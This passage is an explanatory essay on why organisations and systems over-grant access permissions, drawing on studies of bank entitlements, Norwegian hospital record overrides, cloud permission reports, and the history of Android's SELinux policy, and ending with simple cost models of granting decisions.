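Anna has 115 surplus entitlements, 45 from her old job and the project and 70 from the copied profile. Her new colleague starts with the same surplus without having done any of the earlier work.

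Anna and her numbers are invented, but *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007) describes the same practices at real banks. The researchers visited retail and investment banks, and some of them spent three weeks with one investment bank's security group. Large investment banks had thousands of systems and millions of entitlements, and they commonly copied the profile of the person with the most access in a department. IT staff joked that they could trace someone's career through their entitlements. They also described cases in which 50 to 90% of the people with access to a particular data store no longer needed it. Staff chose which cases to mention, so these figures don't show what was typical.

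Counting surplus entitlements can miss the most serious risk, which comes from how entitlements combine. Anna can still issue payments, and she can now edit the records of those payments. Each entitlement is reasonable for somebody, but together they would let her steal money and hide the theft. Sinclair and colleagues call this a "toxic combination" and give the example of a promoted clerk who keeps the right to write checks to help out at busy times.

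*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) cites the case of an employee at the French bank Société Générale who moved from monitoring trades to making them. The bank did not remove his earlier access, and he used it to trade far beyond the permitted limits. The bank reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008.

### Why old access stays in place

Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Most of the interviews were about access to rooms, and three were about files. The people who decided who should have access usually could not see or change the settings. Those who could change the settings often did not know a change was due, and six of them described staff changes nobody had told them about.

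When one network administrator tried to close accounts as soon as people left, managers complained because they had been letting replacements use the old accounts. Responsibility for access is even less clear at banks where an employee works for several managers at once, since each manager may know about only some of the employee's work.

One of the universities solved part of this problem by linking its card system to the registrar's records. When someone joined or left, the system automatically added or removed their access to shared resources. But those records did not show when someone finished a project or stopped needing a particular laboratory, so departments still had to manage that access.

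### Why roles multiply

Roles are supposed to make old access easier to remove. If Anna's first 40 entitlements came from a role for payment clerks, the bank could remove them all in one step when she moved. This works well if everyone with the same job needs the same access.

Suppose a bank has 100 payment clerks, and five of them also issue refunds. If the administrator adds refunds to the clerks' role, 95 people get a permission they don't need. The administrator could create a separate role for the five. But if the clerks are also spread across four countries, and some handle confidential clients, covering every combination would take 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 roles for one job. Seven smaller roles would be enough if each clerk could hold several, but then somebody would have to add and remove them person by person, which roles were meant to avoid.

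Sinclair and colleagues found that a team at one very large retail bank had spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications. The bank expected reviewing the roles to be a lot of work too. A team at another firm estimated that the firm's existing applications would produce far more simple roles than it had employees.

Software can suggest roles by grouping people who have similar entitlements. The investment bank in the study had licensed such a product, but the researchers and some of the bank's staff doubted that the groups would match real jobs. The groups can also preserve existing mistakes. If most of Anna's team had received the same copied profile, the software would treat the profile's excess access as part of the job.

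Some administrators avoid the extra work by refusing exceptions, and four of the people in Bauer's study tried to ban them. The network administrator gave each project group one shared folder and disliked requests for a private folder for only two members. He told people, "I'll do this once but I don't want to be doing this five times." At another organisation, the administrator allowed no exceptions in the door system, so security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms, and the official policy no longer showed everyone who could get in.

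Companies may also keep broad profiles when narrower ones are available. In Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), companies that use Salesforce, the customer-records system, managed more than 80% of access through fixed profiles, although Salesforce recommends smaller sets of permissions that administrators can combine. Many companies made about 5% of their users administrators, but at some the share was nearly 30%.

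### What happens when managers review access

Many companies periodically ask managers to confirm that their staff still need their entitlements. A manager has good reasons to approve everything. If ten employees have 300 entitlements each, reviewing each one for ten seconds would take more than eight hours. People also notice a mistaken removal sooner than a mistaken approval.

By contrast, the review that Sinclair and colleagues observed at the investment bank reduced most employees' active entitlements by 30 to 50%. It covered applications subject to Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law on financial reporting. Employees first reviewed their own access, and together they gave up 15% of their access to whole applications. Knowing that their managers would check the list next may have encouraged them. The researchers thought a strong culture of protecting the firm also helped.

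Many employees gave up access they needed. Some did not recognise an entitlement from its description, or did not know that the green button they clicked every day launched the application on the list. Others gave up one application without realising that another depended on it. People who don't know what an entitlement does can wrongly remove it as easily as wrongly approve it.

The reviewers also had to work from a snapshot, because the bank changed faster than they could check it. One group of 3,000 people had 1,000 structural changes in a few months. After the review, the security staff could not tell how much safer the bank was, because removing twice as many entitlements from one person as from another doesn't necessarily reduce the risk twice as much.

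Reviews can also fail because people put them off. One administrator interviewed by Bauer and colleagues sent out access lists every month, but two people who regularly received such lists checked them only once or twice a year, and occasionally found someone who should not have had access. Neither study recorded managers approving everything, though both were small and the bank was unusually committed to security.

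In *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) later drew on 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and called current practice "dysfunctional at best". Such interviews and visits can explain how access grows but cannot show how much surplus access a typical company has.

### How hospital exceptions became routine

Hospitals have a stronger reason than banks to grant broad access, because a refusal can delay treatment. They also can't easily predict which patients a doctor or nurse will need to help. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records, cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. Of these, 26.5% had been unable to do some of their work because they lacked access, but 17.6% admitted that they had read a patient's record at least once out of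 curiosity or for another reason they did not consider legitimate.

Norwegian hospitals let staff override a denial of access in two ways. The everyday override is for ordinary work the rules did not anticipate, and the user gives a reason, often by picking one from a list. Emergency access usually has extra safeguards, such as requiring the user to type an explanation and re-enter their password.

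Hystad reports that Røstad studied one month's records from eight hospitals in central Norway and found that staff used the override meant for ordinary work 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times they opened a record. They used emergency access only 67 times.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analyzed a hospital system's logs in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* and concluded that staff used overrides too often for them to count as exceptions. The logs were so large, and many of the reasons staff gave were so uninformative, that nobody could realistically check them for misuse. But some reasons were specific enough to show which needs the normal rules should have covered.

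At Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, a third of the most frequent users of the everyday override did not deliberately choose the reason they gave for using it. Researchers also interviewed 17 frequent users. About half found the override irritating, and the other half said people get used to it. Hystad cites these results. They look like habituation, but nobody had measured whether the same people once chose more carefully.

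Many hospitals elsewhere rely on logs instead of blocking access. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) attributes this to the difficulty of writing and maintaining the rules in advance. The University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million log records in one week. An auditor who spent a minute on each would need over 30 working years to review them all. Magnussen and Stavik, in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated the work at a large Norwegian hospital and found that checking even a few percent of the overrides would take a great deal of time.

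Software can reduce the number of records people have to check. *Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes a system that looks for a legitimate reason for each access, so auditors can concentrate on the ones it cannot explain. Oslo University Hospital instead tested software that looked for unusual patterns in about 7.3 million record views. According to Hystad, it gave 150 views an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number, but it does not show how much misuse the software missed.

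The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection found that hospitals and clinics often grant too much access from the start. Its report, *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*, covers audits of eight care providers. Seven did not limit staff to the access they strictly needed for their tasks. The same number had never analysed their staff's needs or the risks.

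### How much access do people and programs use?

Most cloud accounts belong to programs. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted ten program accounts for every human one, and more than 80% of the program accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. A program's account can stay open after people stop using the program. An account with permission to do everything also gains access to each new service the cloud provider adds.

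Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) and the two later reports give these figures:

| Report | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | More than 150 organisations | More than 90% of accounts used less than 5% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2023 | More than 500 risk assessments | Accounts used 1% of their permissions |
| Oso, 2026 | 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions | Workers used 4% of permissions in 90 days |

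Microsoft's earlier result is the share of accounts below a threshold, and its later one is an overall usage figure. The same set of accounts could produce both, so the two results do not show that the problem got worse.

The result can depend heavily on the method of averaging. Suppose an administrator has 40,000 permissions and uses 400 of them (1%), while a clerk has 20 and uses 10 (50%). The average of the two percentages is 25.5%, but together the two people used 410 of 40,020 permissions, or about 1%. Microsoft does not explain which method it used in 2023. More than half of the accounts in that report had every permission on every resource, and accounts like these lower the figure under either method.

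Inactive accounts also lower the 1% figure. More than 60% of the accounts in the 2023 report had done nothing for 90 days. If the figure is an average across accounts, the active ones must have used at least 2.5% of their permissions on average.

Oso reports that workers who took any action used 17% of their permissions, about four times the headline figure. If both numbers count permissions in the same way, roughly three-quarters of all permissions belonged to people who used none of them for 90 days. A company could probably remove most of that access without disrupting anyone's daily work, but removing active workers' unused permissions would take more care.

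As with broad OAuth scopes, the usage figures don't show how much data each permission covers. Oso counts a permission to read documents as fully used once the worker reads a single one. It therefore measured data access separately and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. The unopened records matter more if an AI agent inherits the worker's account, because the agent could read them far faster than a person.

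Both companies sell tools for managing permissions, so they benefit from alarming figures. Oso acknowledges that its data comes from companies that already invest in controlling access, and other companies may differ. Independent academic work, such as the tests of GitHub jobs by Moazen and colleagues, also found that over-granting was common but much of it was harmless.

### Removing access that nobody uses

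The simplest remedy is to remove permissions that an account has not used for a set period. Both of Microsoft's reports recommend this, but neither gives results from customers who tried it. Usage records could have prevented some of the mistakes in the bank's review, because they would have shown which applications employees launched every day, even if the employees did not know the applications' names. But they would not show that someone still needs a permission for a rare job, so that permission could be removed by mistake.

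A company can reduce this risk by removing access from dormant accounts first and by giving people a quick way to get a permission back. But employees who have lost access when they needed it may ask for more than necessary next time, or resist further removals.

### Granting access for a limited time

Another remedy is to grant a permission only for the hours in which someone needs it. Microsoft recommends this for high-risk permissions, with an approval step before each grant. If Anna needs to edit payment records for only 2 of the week's 168 hours, she would hold that permission only for those two. Someone who stole her password usually couldn't edit the records unless they also requested the permission in her name and got approval.

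Time limits cause trouble when plans change or nobody is available to approve a request. One administrator in Bauer's study gave temporary staff an end date, after which the system removed their access. This generally worked well, but sometimes a manager forgot to report a change of plan and the person was locked out. A university administrator handled emergencies at night more flexibly, by giving callers a door code over the phone and changing it the next day.

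Norwegian hospitals have tried a more ambitious version, in which decisions about a patient's treatment determine who can open the record. For example, when a patient is referred or admitted, the staff who will treat them can open the record until they no longer need it. Norway's standard for patient records has included this approach since 2001.

Sørlandet Hospital introduced its access control software in 2012 but gave staff broader standing access than planned, partly so that they would have to override fewer refusals. According to Hystad, the software could not accommodate every employee's way of working, and staff found the frequent overrides cumbersome. After questioning staff and system managers in several rounds, Hystad concluded that staff still needed to use overrides extensively to keep patients safe.

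### Writing policies from logs

A company can record what an account does and build a new policy from the log, instead of trimming an existing grant. This suits programs better than people, because a program tends to repeat the same operations while people's work varies more. The method worked for nearly all the GitHub jobs that Moazen and colleagues tested, but even a program may need new permissions after an update.

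A log also records actions that people should not have taken. A hospital that built its policy from past record views would treat views by curious staff as evidence that they needed access. Similarly, audit2allow can turn an attack on a Linux server into a rule that permits it. Someone who knows the work therefore has to check the policy before it takes effect, and that person may have as much trouble understanding the entitlements as the employees in the bank's review did.

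## Where have fine-grained permissions held?

Fedora's developers gave up their strict SELinux policy within a year. On Android, Google instead started with a policy that allowed almost everything, tightened it over about two years, and made every phone manufacturer enforce it. By September 2020, SELinux was protecting more than 98% of Android devices (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *SEPAL*), though manufacturers still weakened the policy by adding their own rules.

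### Enforcement in stages

SELinux on an Android phone does a different job from the permissions that users see. In an example from *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018), when an app asks for the phone's location, SELinux always lets the request through to Android's location service, which checks whether the user has granted permission. SELinux only ensures that no program except that service can read the GPS hardware directly. Its detailed rules therefore mostly describe Android's own components, which Google knows in advance.

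The NSA released its Android version of SELinux in January 2012, and three days later Google invited the agency to submit it, according to a timeline by Smalley (2014), who led the work at the NSA. Google then introduced it in three steps, which the Android Open Source Project describes in its documentation.

| Android version | Released | What SELinux did by default |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | July 2013 | Logged violations but blocked nothing |
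| 4.4 | October 2013 | Enforced rules for four core services |
| 5.0 | November 2014 | Enforced rules for every process |

The four services in Android 4.4 installed apps, managed the network, managed storage and started new apps. They ran with an administrator's full powers, so an attacker who took over one of them could usually take over the phone.

### The change that allowed almost everything

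In May 2013, two months before Android 4.3 came out, a Google engineer replaced most of Android's SELinux policy with rules that permitted nearly any access. Android Open Source Project's *Make all domains unconfined* (2013), the note attached to the change, says that this would stop the policy from generating denials and that "these rules will be incrementally tightened to improve security". ("Domain" is SELinux's term for a running program's type.)

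Im and colleagues measured the effect as part of a study of 16,100 commits, or recorded changes, to Android's policy between January 2012 and August 2018. They could not simply count rules, because one rule can cover a single program or a group that includes almost all of them. They therefore broke each rule into "boxes". A box is one combination of a process type, a resource type, a kind of resource and an operation, much like a single entry in a cell of the access matrix. For a rule about one kind of resource:

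boxes = process types × resource types × operations

The earlier rule that lets a web server look up, open and read its pages covers 3 boxes (1 × 1 × 3). If it applied to 50 process types instead of one, it would cover 150.

The May 2013 change cut the policy from about 1,000 rules to 200, but the number of permitted boxes rose nearly elevenfold, from 214,000 to 2,315,000. The average went from 214 boxes per rule to more than 11,500, so the number of rules was a poor measure of how much the policy allowed.

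Im and colleagues found no public explanation beyond the note. They suggest that Google was under pressure to ship quickly as Android's market share grew, and wanted manufacturers to start experimenting with SELinux. The change did ordinary users little harm at the time, because Android's default settings didn't yet block anything.

### Tightening one service at a time

Google next enforced the rules for most of the unconfined processes. The rules allowed those processes to do almost anything, so enforcing them should have had no visible effect, but any restriction added later would work immediately. In *AndroidSystemSEPolicy*, Kralevich set out the procedure for restricting each service. Developers would write narrow rules for it, run it in permissive mode to find what they had missed, and enforce the rules after a few days of testing.

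*Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux* (Smalley, 2014) reports how many SELinux domains were confined on Google's Nexus 5 phone. Android 4.4 confined 4 of 47, a preview of the next version confined 49 of 61, and the version then in development confined 62 of 65.

Developers also removed powers from the remaining unconfined domains. For example, these domains could no longer connect to the internet unless someone wrote a rule for the specific service that needed to. The policy also stopped every domain, confined or not, from reading the kernel's memory directly or switching SELinux to permissive mode. Developers rewrote one service so that it no longer needed to read that memory. Im and colleagues found that the number of boxes fell in several large steps while the number of rules barely changed. By Android 6.0, no process used the unconfined rules.

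Sometimes Google had to redesign the software before it could narrow the permissions. In 2015 a researcher disclosed Stagefright, a flaw that let a malicious media file run code with the permissions of Android's media service. Google fixed the flaw, then split the service into several smaller ones, including one for reading media files and one for running the camera. None of them could write to ordinary files any more.

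This split increased the number of boxes because each new service needed its own entries. A rising box count can therefore mean that developers have divided access more finely rather than loosened it. The May 2013 figures are not ambiguous in this way, because the purpose of the change is clear from the note.

### Stopping permissions from coming back

Smalley warned that "what policy takes away, policy can give back again", particularly when manufacturers customise it. Android's main protection against this is the neverallow rule, for example:

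`neverallow domain init:binder call;`

Here `domain` covers virtually every process, `init` is the first process that Android starts, and Binder is the channel that processes use to call one another. If a developer adds a rule that lets an app call `init` through Binder, the policy will not compile, so the developer finds out while building the phone's software.

A neverallow rule limits what people can later add to an SELinux policy. It changes nothing on a finished phone, because SELinux already blocks whatever no rule allows. Manufacturers could once have deleted the rule, but from Android 5.1 Google did not allow them to change its neverallow rules.

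Google could insist on this because it licenses its app store only for phones that pass its compatibility tests. The tests for Android 5.0 checked only the domains Google had defined, so a manufacturer's own domains could break the rules. The tests for 5.1 covered every process. Reshetova and colleagues found that manufacturers fixed some mistakes in their 5.1 updates, mainly because of these tests.

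The fixed rules also caused problems for manufacturers with legitimate needs. Many phones have a protected area of the processor for sensitive work, and some designs required ordinary apps to reach a driver (the code that operates a piece of hardware) to share memory with that area. The 5.1 rules prohibited this, so manufacturers had to work around them.

Google has continued to add requirements. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules for Android 17 forbid manufacturers from running their own services in Google's core domains, a ban that was not in the Android 12 version, *9.7. Security Features*. Both versions forbid manufacturers from letting users or app developers configure SELinux and from showing a message when it blocks something.

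### What manufacturers added

Google's policy covers only the standard parts of Android. When version 5.0 required rules for every process, manufacturers had to write them for their own drivers, services and apps, often with little experience and a release date approaching. Reshetova and colleagues examined the policies on eight phones from different product lines and found that they were 1.1 to 3.2 times the size of Google's.

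LG's G3 had 15,921 allow rules, compared with 4,096 in Google's reference policy. The Nexus 5, which LG built for Google, had 4,972. A phone with more components needs more rules, so a larger policy is not necessarily too loose. But the G3 had more than 900 rules for a single domain shared by system apps, where the reference policy had 46.

Apps that share a domain all get any permission that one of them needs. LG had put McAfee's antivirus program in one such domain, whose rules allowed access to the camera and telephone functions. McAfee's app also requested this access in Google's app store. The researchers could not prove which rules LG had added for McAfee, but they recommended giving such powerful apps their own domains.

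Yu and colleagues studied far more phones, collecting 774 versions of phone software from 72 manufacturers. They trained a program on Google's policy to recognise rules that looked risky or unnecessary. It flagged about 5% of the rules manufacturers had added in Android 5, 13% in Android 6, 8% in Android 7 and 18% in Android 9. The share fell in Android 7 after researchers had publicised common mistakes and Google had split up some overly broad types, but it had risen again by Android 9.

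The program could be wrong because it treated departures from Google's habits as suspicious. When the researchers checked 368 flagged rules on a Huawei phone by hand, they confirmed that 77% were unnecessary and too permissive. Another 11% were false alarms, and they could not classify the rest. The percentages also cover only what manufacturers added. Across all versions, the program flagged about 12% of 3.5 million additions, or roughly 1% of the more than 40 million detailed rules in the policies.

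Even so, one or two bad rules can expose a flaw to attackers. Some phones with MediaTek chips had a flaw in a storage driver that Google's policy allowed only one service to reach. On several of these phones, added rules let the telephone service contact a maintenance program and that program contact the driver. An attacker who could reach the telephone service then had a path to the flaw. In tests of other flagged rules, Yu and colleagues took control of a phone's screen-lock password and used a camera without requesting permission.

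### Did the rules stop attacks?

According to Smalley, SELinux in Android 4.4 prevented attackers from exploiting a flaw that had been in the storage service since 2010. Google didn't fix the flaw itself until version 4.4.3.

The most detailed figures come from *Android*, in which Google engineer Vander Stoep (2016) examined kernel flaws reported between January 2014 and April 2016. Apps reached many of these flaws by sending commands to drivers. SELinux could originally allow or block only the whole channel for these commands, so Google added rules for individual commands. Those rules cut the Wi-Fi and network commands available to apps from hundreds to 29 and, on the Nexus 6, the graphics commands from 36 to 16.

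On that phone, the restrictions blocked all the Wi-Fi flaws that apps had been able to reach, and half the graphics flaws. These results probably overstate the policy's benefit somewhat, because Google used the same list of flaws to decide what to restrict, and the effect varied between phones. But the Wi-Fi case shows the value of a central policy. The drivers' developers should have protected each vulnerable function with a check for the Linux capability `CAP_NET_ADMIN` but failed to do so correctly, and a single list of permitted commands made up for all of those errors.

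Reports of kernel flaws rose over the same period. Vander Stoep attributed the rise partly to SELinux, which had made taking over an administrator's process much less useful to attackers. Google had also begun paying more for such reports, which would have increased their number by itself. An attacker who controls the kernel can bypass even a very good SELinux policy.

### Default filters and buttons that grant access

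A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Linux's seccomp feature can limit a program to a list of permitted calls. Vander Stoep (2016) announced in *Protecting Android with more Linux kernel defenses* that Google required every Android 7 phone to support seccomp and used it on two of the new media services.

A developer can write a useful system-call filter without knowing what each app is for. On one common type of phone processor, the kernel offered 364 system calls, but Android's standard library provided only 204 of them. A filter could in principle block the other 160, or 44%, with little effect on ordinary apps.

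Docker, a widely used program for running containers, applies a filter like this by default. It blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, and most Docker users never need to learn which ones. The default protects far more software than developers would protect on their own, since few of the packages that Alhindi and Hallett examined used such mechanisms directly. But the filter is much looser than one written for a single program, and users can switch it off with one option. For years Kubernetes ran containers without a filter unless somebody asked for one, so the same container could be filtered on a programmer's laptop but not on the company's servers.

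User-driven access control, which Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012, also narrows access. An app that needs the camera leaves a space on its screen, and the operating system draws the camera button there. The app cannot press the button or disguise it. When the user presses the button, the system takes a picture and gives the picture to the app.

The user's action determines what the app receives, as with Android's photo picker. The app can still misuse the picture, but it gains no lasting access to the camera.

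### What these cases have in common

None of these designs interrupts people with questions about permissions. SELinux on Fedora didn't either, yet many people turned it off, so the lack of interruptions can't be the whole explanation. On Android, the owner can't turn SELinux off, and neither can a manufacturer that wants Google's app store, so when the policy breaks something, someone has to correct the rule or change the software. Docker's users can turn off its filter, but it blocks so little that they seldom have a reason to.

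In each case, a small group of specialists wrote the rules. Im and colleagues found that Google made nearly all the important changes to Android's policy, while most outside contributions fixed typos or added simple missing rules. Expertise appears to have helped, since less experienced manufacturers did worse when they wrote their own rules. But experts also wrote Fedora's strict policy, and it failed because administrators set up their machines in ways those experts had not foreseen.

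Knowing the software helped Google. It could test Android's core services together before releasing them, and phone owners rarely rearrange system files. Apps are much less predictable, and Google put most downloaded ones in a shared SELinux domain rather than writing separate rules for each. It left decisions about cameras, contacts and locations to users. SELinux has therefore succeeded on Android mostly at restricting known programs with stable needs.

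Automatic tests preserved that success, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to prohibit. In November 2018, Android's allow and neverallow rules together covered 3% of all possible permissions. SELinux blocks the other 97% by default, many of which are meaningless, but a manufacturer could allow any of them without failing a neverallow test. This helps explain how the share of suspicious additions could rise after the tests became stricter.

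*SELint* (Reshetova, Bonazzi and Asokan, 2016) proposed a more flexible check than neverallow rules. A few experts would configure a program to look for risky rules, and all of a manufacturer's developers would run it on their changes. Because the program would only give warnings, a manufacturer could still make a justified exception, but a developer in a hurry could also ignore them.

### The cost of a growing policy

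Android's policy became harder to understand as it became more precise. By July 2017 it distinguished 91 kinds of resource and 1,603 operations on them, with almost no public documentation. Based on growth up to 2018, Im and colleagues projected that the number of rules could double in two years. The number of "boxes", the primitive units that the rules expand into, was growing even faster.

Rules also overlapped. In one case, 23 rules each allowed Android's main system process to search the same type of folder, and many of them did not mention that process by name. An engineer would have to find and change all 23 to remove this access. Other rules were very broad. Five rules in Android 9 covered more than 110,000 boxes, so an engineer who wanted to exempt a few processes would have to break up a rule that applied to nearly everything.

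Tizen, another Linux-based system for phones and other devices, took a simpler approach. Its developers redesigned the central policy for version 3.0 to separate only the main parts of the system, and moved apps' permissions into a different component. The policy had 2,134 rules in both version 3.0 and version 4.0, despite large changes to the rest of the system. Im and colleagues did not judge which system was safer, since Tizen's smaller policy might leave out distinctions that matter.

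## What explains the drift towards over-granting?

SELinux lasted on Android largely because Google knew its own software and could stop manufacturers from loosening the rules. Most people who grant access have neither advantage. They cannot foresee every need, and they hear about a wrong refusal much sooner than about an unneeded permission. If an attacker uses that permission, someone else may bear the loss. Adding a permission is also less risky for them than removing one. Careful decisions take time, and the available permissions may not match the task. Each of these causes explains only some of the failures.

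### Many small chances of a mistake

Suppose a program needs n permissions, and the author of its policy overlooks each one with probability e. If the mistakes are independent:

chance that something breaks = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If an author overlooks one permission in a thousand (e = 0.1%), a program that needs 50 permissions has about a 5% chance of breaking, and one that needs 500 has a 39% chance. To get that 39% down to 5%, the author could overlook only about one permission in 10,000.

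Finer permissions therefore make a narrow policy harder to get right, even if the author takes as much care over each permission as before. If a vendor split each of the 50 permissions into ten and the program needed all the pieces, its chance of breaking would rise from 5% to 39%. A broad rule avoids this risk because it includes whatever the author overlooked. But the formula overestimates this increase if mistakes come in clusters. An author who forgets a whole feature may miss all ten of its permissions, which breaks the program no more often than missing a single coarse one.

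Changing needs make mistakes more likely. *Budget-aware role based access control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) gives healthcare as an example of a setting where an administrator cannot anticipate every legitimate need. But people over-grant even when they know what a program needs, as developers on Amazon's cloud did with their own code.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

People complain about wrong refusals but rarely notice wrong grants, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975. This difference alone can produce over-granting, even if a policy is equally likely to err in either direction when it is written. Suppose a company's new policy leaves out 100 permissions that people need and includes 100 that nobody needs. Over the next year, employees request and get 90 of the missing permissions, while reviewers find and remove 10 of the surplus ones. The policy now has 10 permissions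 missing and 90 surplus.

The repairs can add to the surplus, because an administrator in a hurry may copy a colleague's whole profile or install a broad rule from audit2allow. If each of the 90 repairs added two unneeded permissions, the surplus would be 270.

If this explanation is right, over-granting should decline where an unnecessary permission causes problems as quickly as a missing one. Android's neverallow rules made some unnecessary permissions cause problems immediately, because a forbidden rule would not compile, but manufacturers kept adding suspicious rules that no test prohibited.

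### Who pays for a wrong decision

Someone who does notice a surplus may still have a reason to leave it alone. Consider a manager deciding whether to give an employee a permission. If the manager refuses and the employee turns out to need it, which has probability p, the refusal costs D in lost work. If the manager agrees and somebody misuses the permission, which has probability q, the loss is L. The manager bears only a share s of that loss, because most of it falls on the organisation or its customers. A manager who counts only their own costs will grant the permission when:

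pD > sqL

In an invented example, an employee has a 5% chance of needing a permission, and a refusal would then cost $200. If the permission is granted, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse, which would cost $500,000, of which the manager would bear a tenth. The expected cost of refusing is therefore $10, while the expected cost of granting is $5 to the manager and $50 to the organisation, so the manager grants a permission that the organisation would prefer to refuse.

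With these numbers, the manager grants any permission that has more than a 2.5% chance of being needed, while the organisation would want the chance to be above 25%, so the manager over-grants every permission in between.

On the same numbers, the manager has little reason to remove existing permissions. Removing 50 such permissions would save the organisation $2,500 in expected losses and cause $500 in expected disruption. But the manager's own share of the savings would be only $250, and there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) that at least one removal would interrupt somebody's work. Herley (2009) described a similar problem with withdrawing outdated security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, and compared it to declassifying documents, where the person who decides bears all the downside and gets none of the benefit.

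The model assumes that the manager bears the full loss from a refusal. A security team may instead take the blame for a breach, while other people lose working time to refusals. It would then refuse too many requests until the people it obstructed worked around it or got the rules changed. Lampson (2009), who had described the access matrix almost four decades earlier, argued that organisations swing between too much security and too little because they don't know the risks or the costs. "Tight security usually leads first to paralysis and then to weak security," Lampson wrote, adding that nobody complains about weak security until there is a crisis. Fedora's strict policy followed this pattern within a few months.

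People also over-grant when they would bear much of the loss themselves. Phone owners decide about their own photos and messages, yet they approved most requests, including some they were later unhappy with. They more likely wanted the feature, misunderstood the permission or thought misuse unlikely.

### Is careful attention worth the effort?

Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. The paper deals with passwords, fake websites and browser warnings, but its test applies to any security task that everyone has to do. The effort should cost less than the harm it prevents:

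cost of the effort per person < reduction in the chance of becoming a victim × harm to each victim

In one of Herley's examples, an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Even advice that prevented every attack would save time overall only if it took each user less than one second a day, because everyone has to follow it and few would have become victims. Herley estimates that checking web addresses for a minute a day would take users 164 times as much time as they lost to fake websites. Banks covered most of the stolen money.

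According to Herley, experts tend to miss this because they think about the worst case, while users judge by what usually happens to them, and usually they come to no harm. If one user in a hundred becomes a victim, the harm to a victim is a hundred times the average harm per user.

Android's prompts do better on this test. Participants in the ten-country study made about 21 permission decisions a month. If each careful decision takes five seconds, that is 21 minutes a year. If a misused permission takes up ten hours of its victim's time, careful reading would be worth the time if it protected at least one person in 29 each year. That is still a lot to expect, but the calculation counts only lost time, and people also refuse requests because they dislike sharing their data.

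Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, treat effort as limited. They interviewed 17 employees at two large companies and found that people weighed the benefits and drawbacks to themselves when deciding whether to follow a security rule. A set of slides on the theory, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort and builds up across tasks. An employee might therefore approve a request without reading it because of the passwords and warnings that came before it. *Comply or die is dead* later analysed interviews with 126 employees, who also described security rules as conflicting with productive work.

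Herley similarly thought that people who have no effort to spare can follow new advice only by dropping some of the old. But the Android studies did not test this, and frequent prompts cannot explain what happened to SELinux on Fedora, where administrators ran out of patience with repairs.

Lampson put more weight on the lack of a simple way to think about security. Without one, people learn only which buttons to press, and their most common rule is to say "OK" to every security question. Lampson wanted policies made of a few general rules and exceptions, short enough for a person to read in full. Android's SELinux policy is nothing like that, but phone owners never have to read or change it, so Lampson's advice matters most for policies that ordinary people have to set themselves.

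### Is the access model at fault?

Miller, Yee and Shapiro blamed over-granting on the way most systems represent access (*Capability Myths Demolished*, 2003). An access list has to name the subjects that may use a file, so administrators prefer subjects that rarely change, such as employees' accounts. A program then usually gets all the powers of the person who started it. Lampson's original access matrix allowed a separate row for every running program, but Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that worked this way.

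Miller and colleagues called least privilege "infeasible" under both access lists and POSIX capabilities. They argued that it has two requirements. A program must be able to start another program with only some of its own permissions, and the system must be able to control access to individual files and other resources as people create them. In practice, access lists don't meet the first requirement. POSIX capabilities, on which Linux based its own, don't meet the second because they divide access into a fixed set of powers. One of them, `CAP_CHOWN`, lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine.

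Some researchers preferred object capabilities, in which a reference to a resource is also the permission to use it. Their example is a compiler that keeps its billing records in a file called BILL. A user asks the compiler to save some debugging output and gives BILL as the file's name. The user doesn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler does, so it overwrites the billing records. With object capabilities, the user would have to hand over permission to write to the file instead of just its name. The user has no such permission for BILL, so the trick would fail.

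Android's photo picker works in a similar way, and nobody has to list in advance which pictures an app might need. Gmail's scopes, by contrast, are too broad for a travel app that needs only messages about flights.

Even with a better access model, somebody still has to decide what each grant should contain, as programmers do with GitHub's fine-grained tokens. Miller and colleagues themselves described their two requirements as necessary but not sufficient.

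In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Gutmann (2015) objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" all sorts of myths, even if the solutions don't work in practice. In the same discussion, Frantz (2015) quoted Jerry Leichter, who admired the paper but thought it was cheating a bit to answer complaints about capabilities with extensions to the model.

### Predictable needs and the power to switch off

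Four cases from Docker, Fedora and Android help separate two of the causes. The cases differ in how well the people who wrote the rules could predict what programs needed, and in whether the people affected could easily turn the control off.

| | People could easily switch it off | They could not |
|---|---|---|
| Needs were predictable | Docker's default filter: users seldom had a reason to disable it | SELinux rules for Android's own services: Google tightened them and they stayed on |
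| Needs were hard to predict | Fedora's strict SELinux policy: many developers disabled it | Phone makers' additions to SELinux: enforcement stayed on, but some rules were too broad |

In these cases, the controls worked well when specialists could predict what access would be needed. When they couldn't, the outcome depended on who could remove the control. If people can't switch a control off, they may over-grant instead. The comparison is rough because the cases also differ in how much the rules block and how experienced the people who wrote them were.

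Prompts and pickers don't fit the table neatly, because the user decides at the moment of need and nobody has to predict it.

### When is over-granting the right choice?

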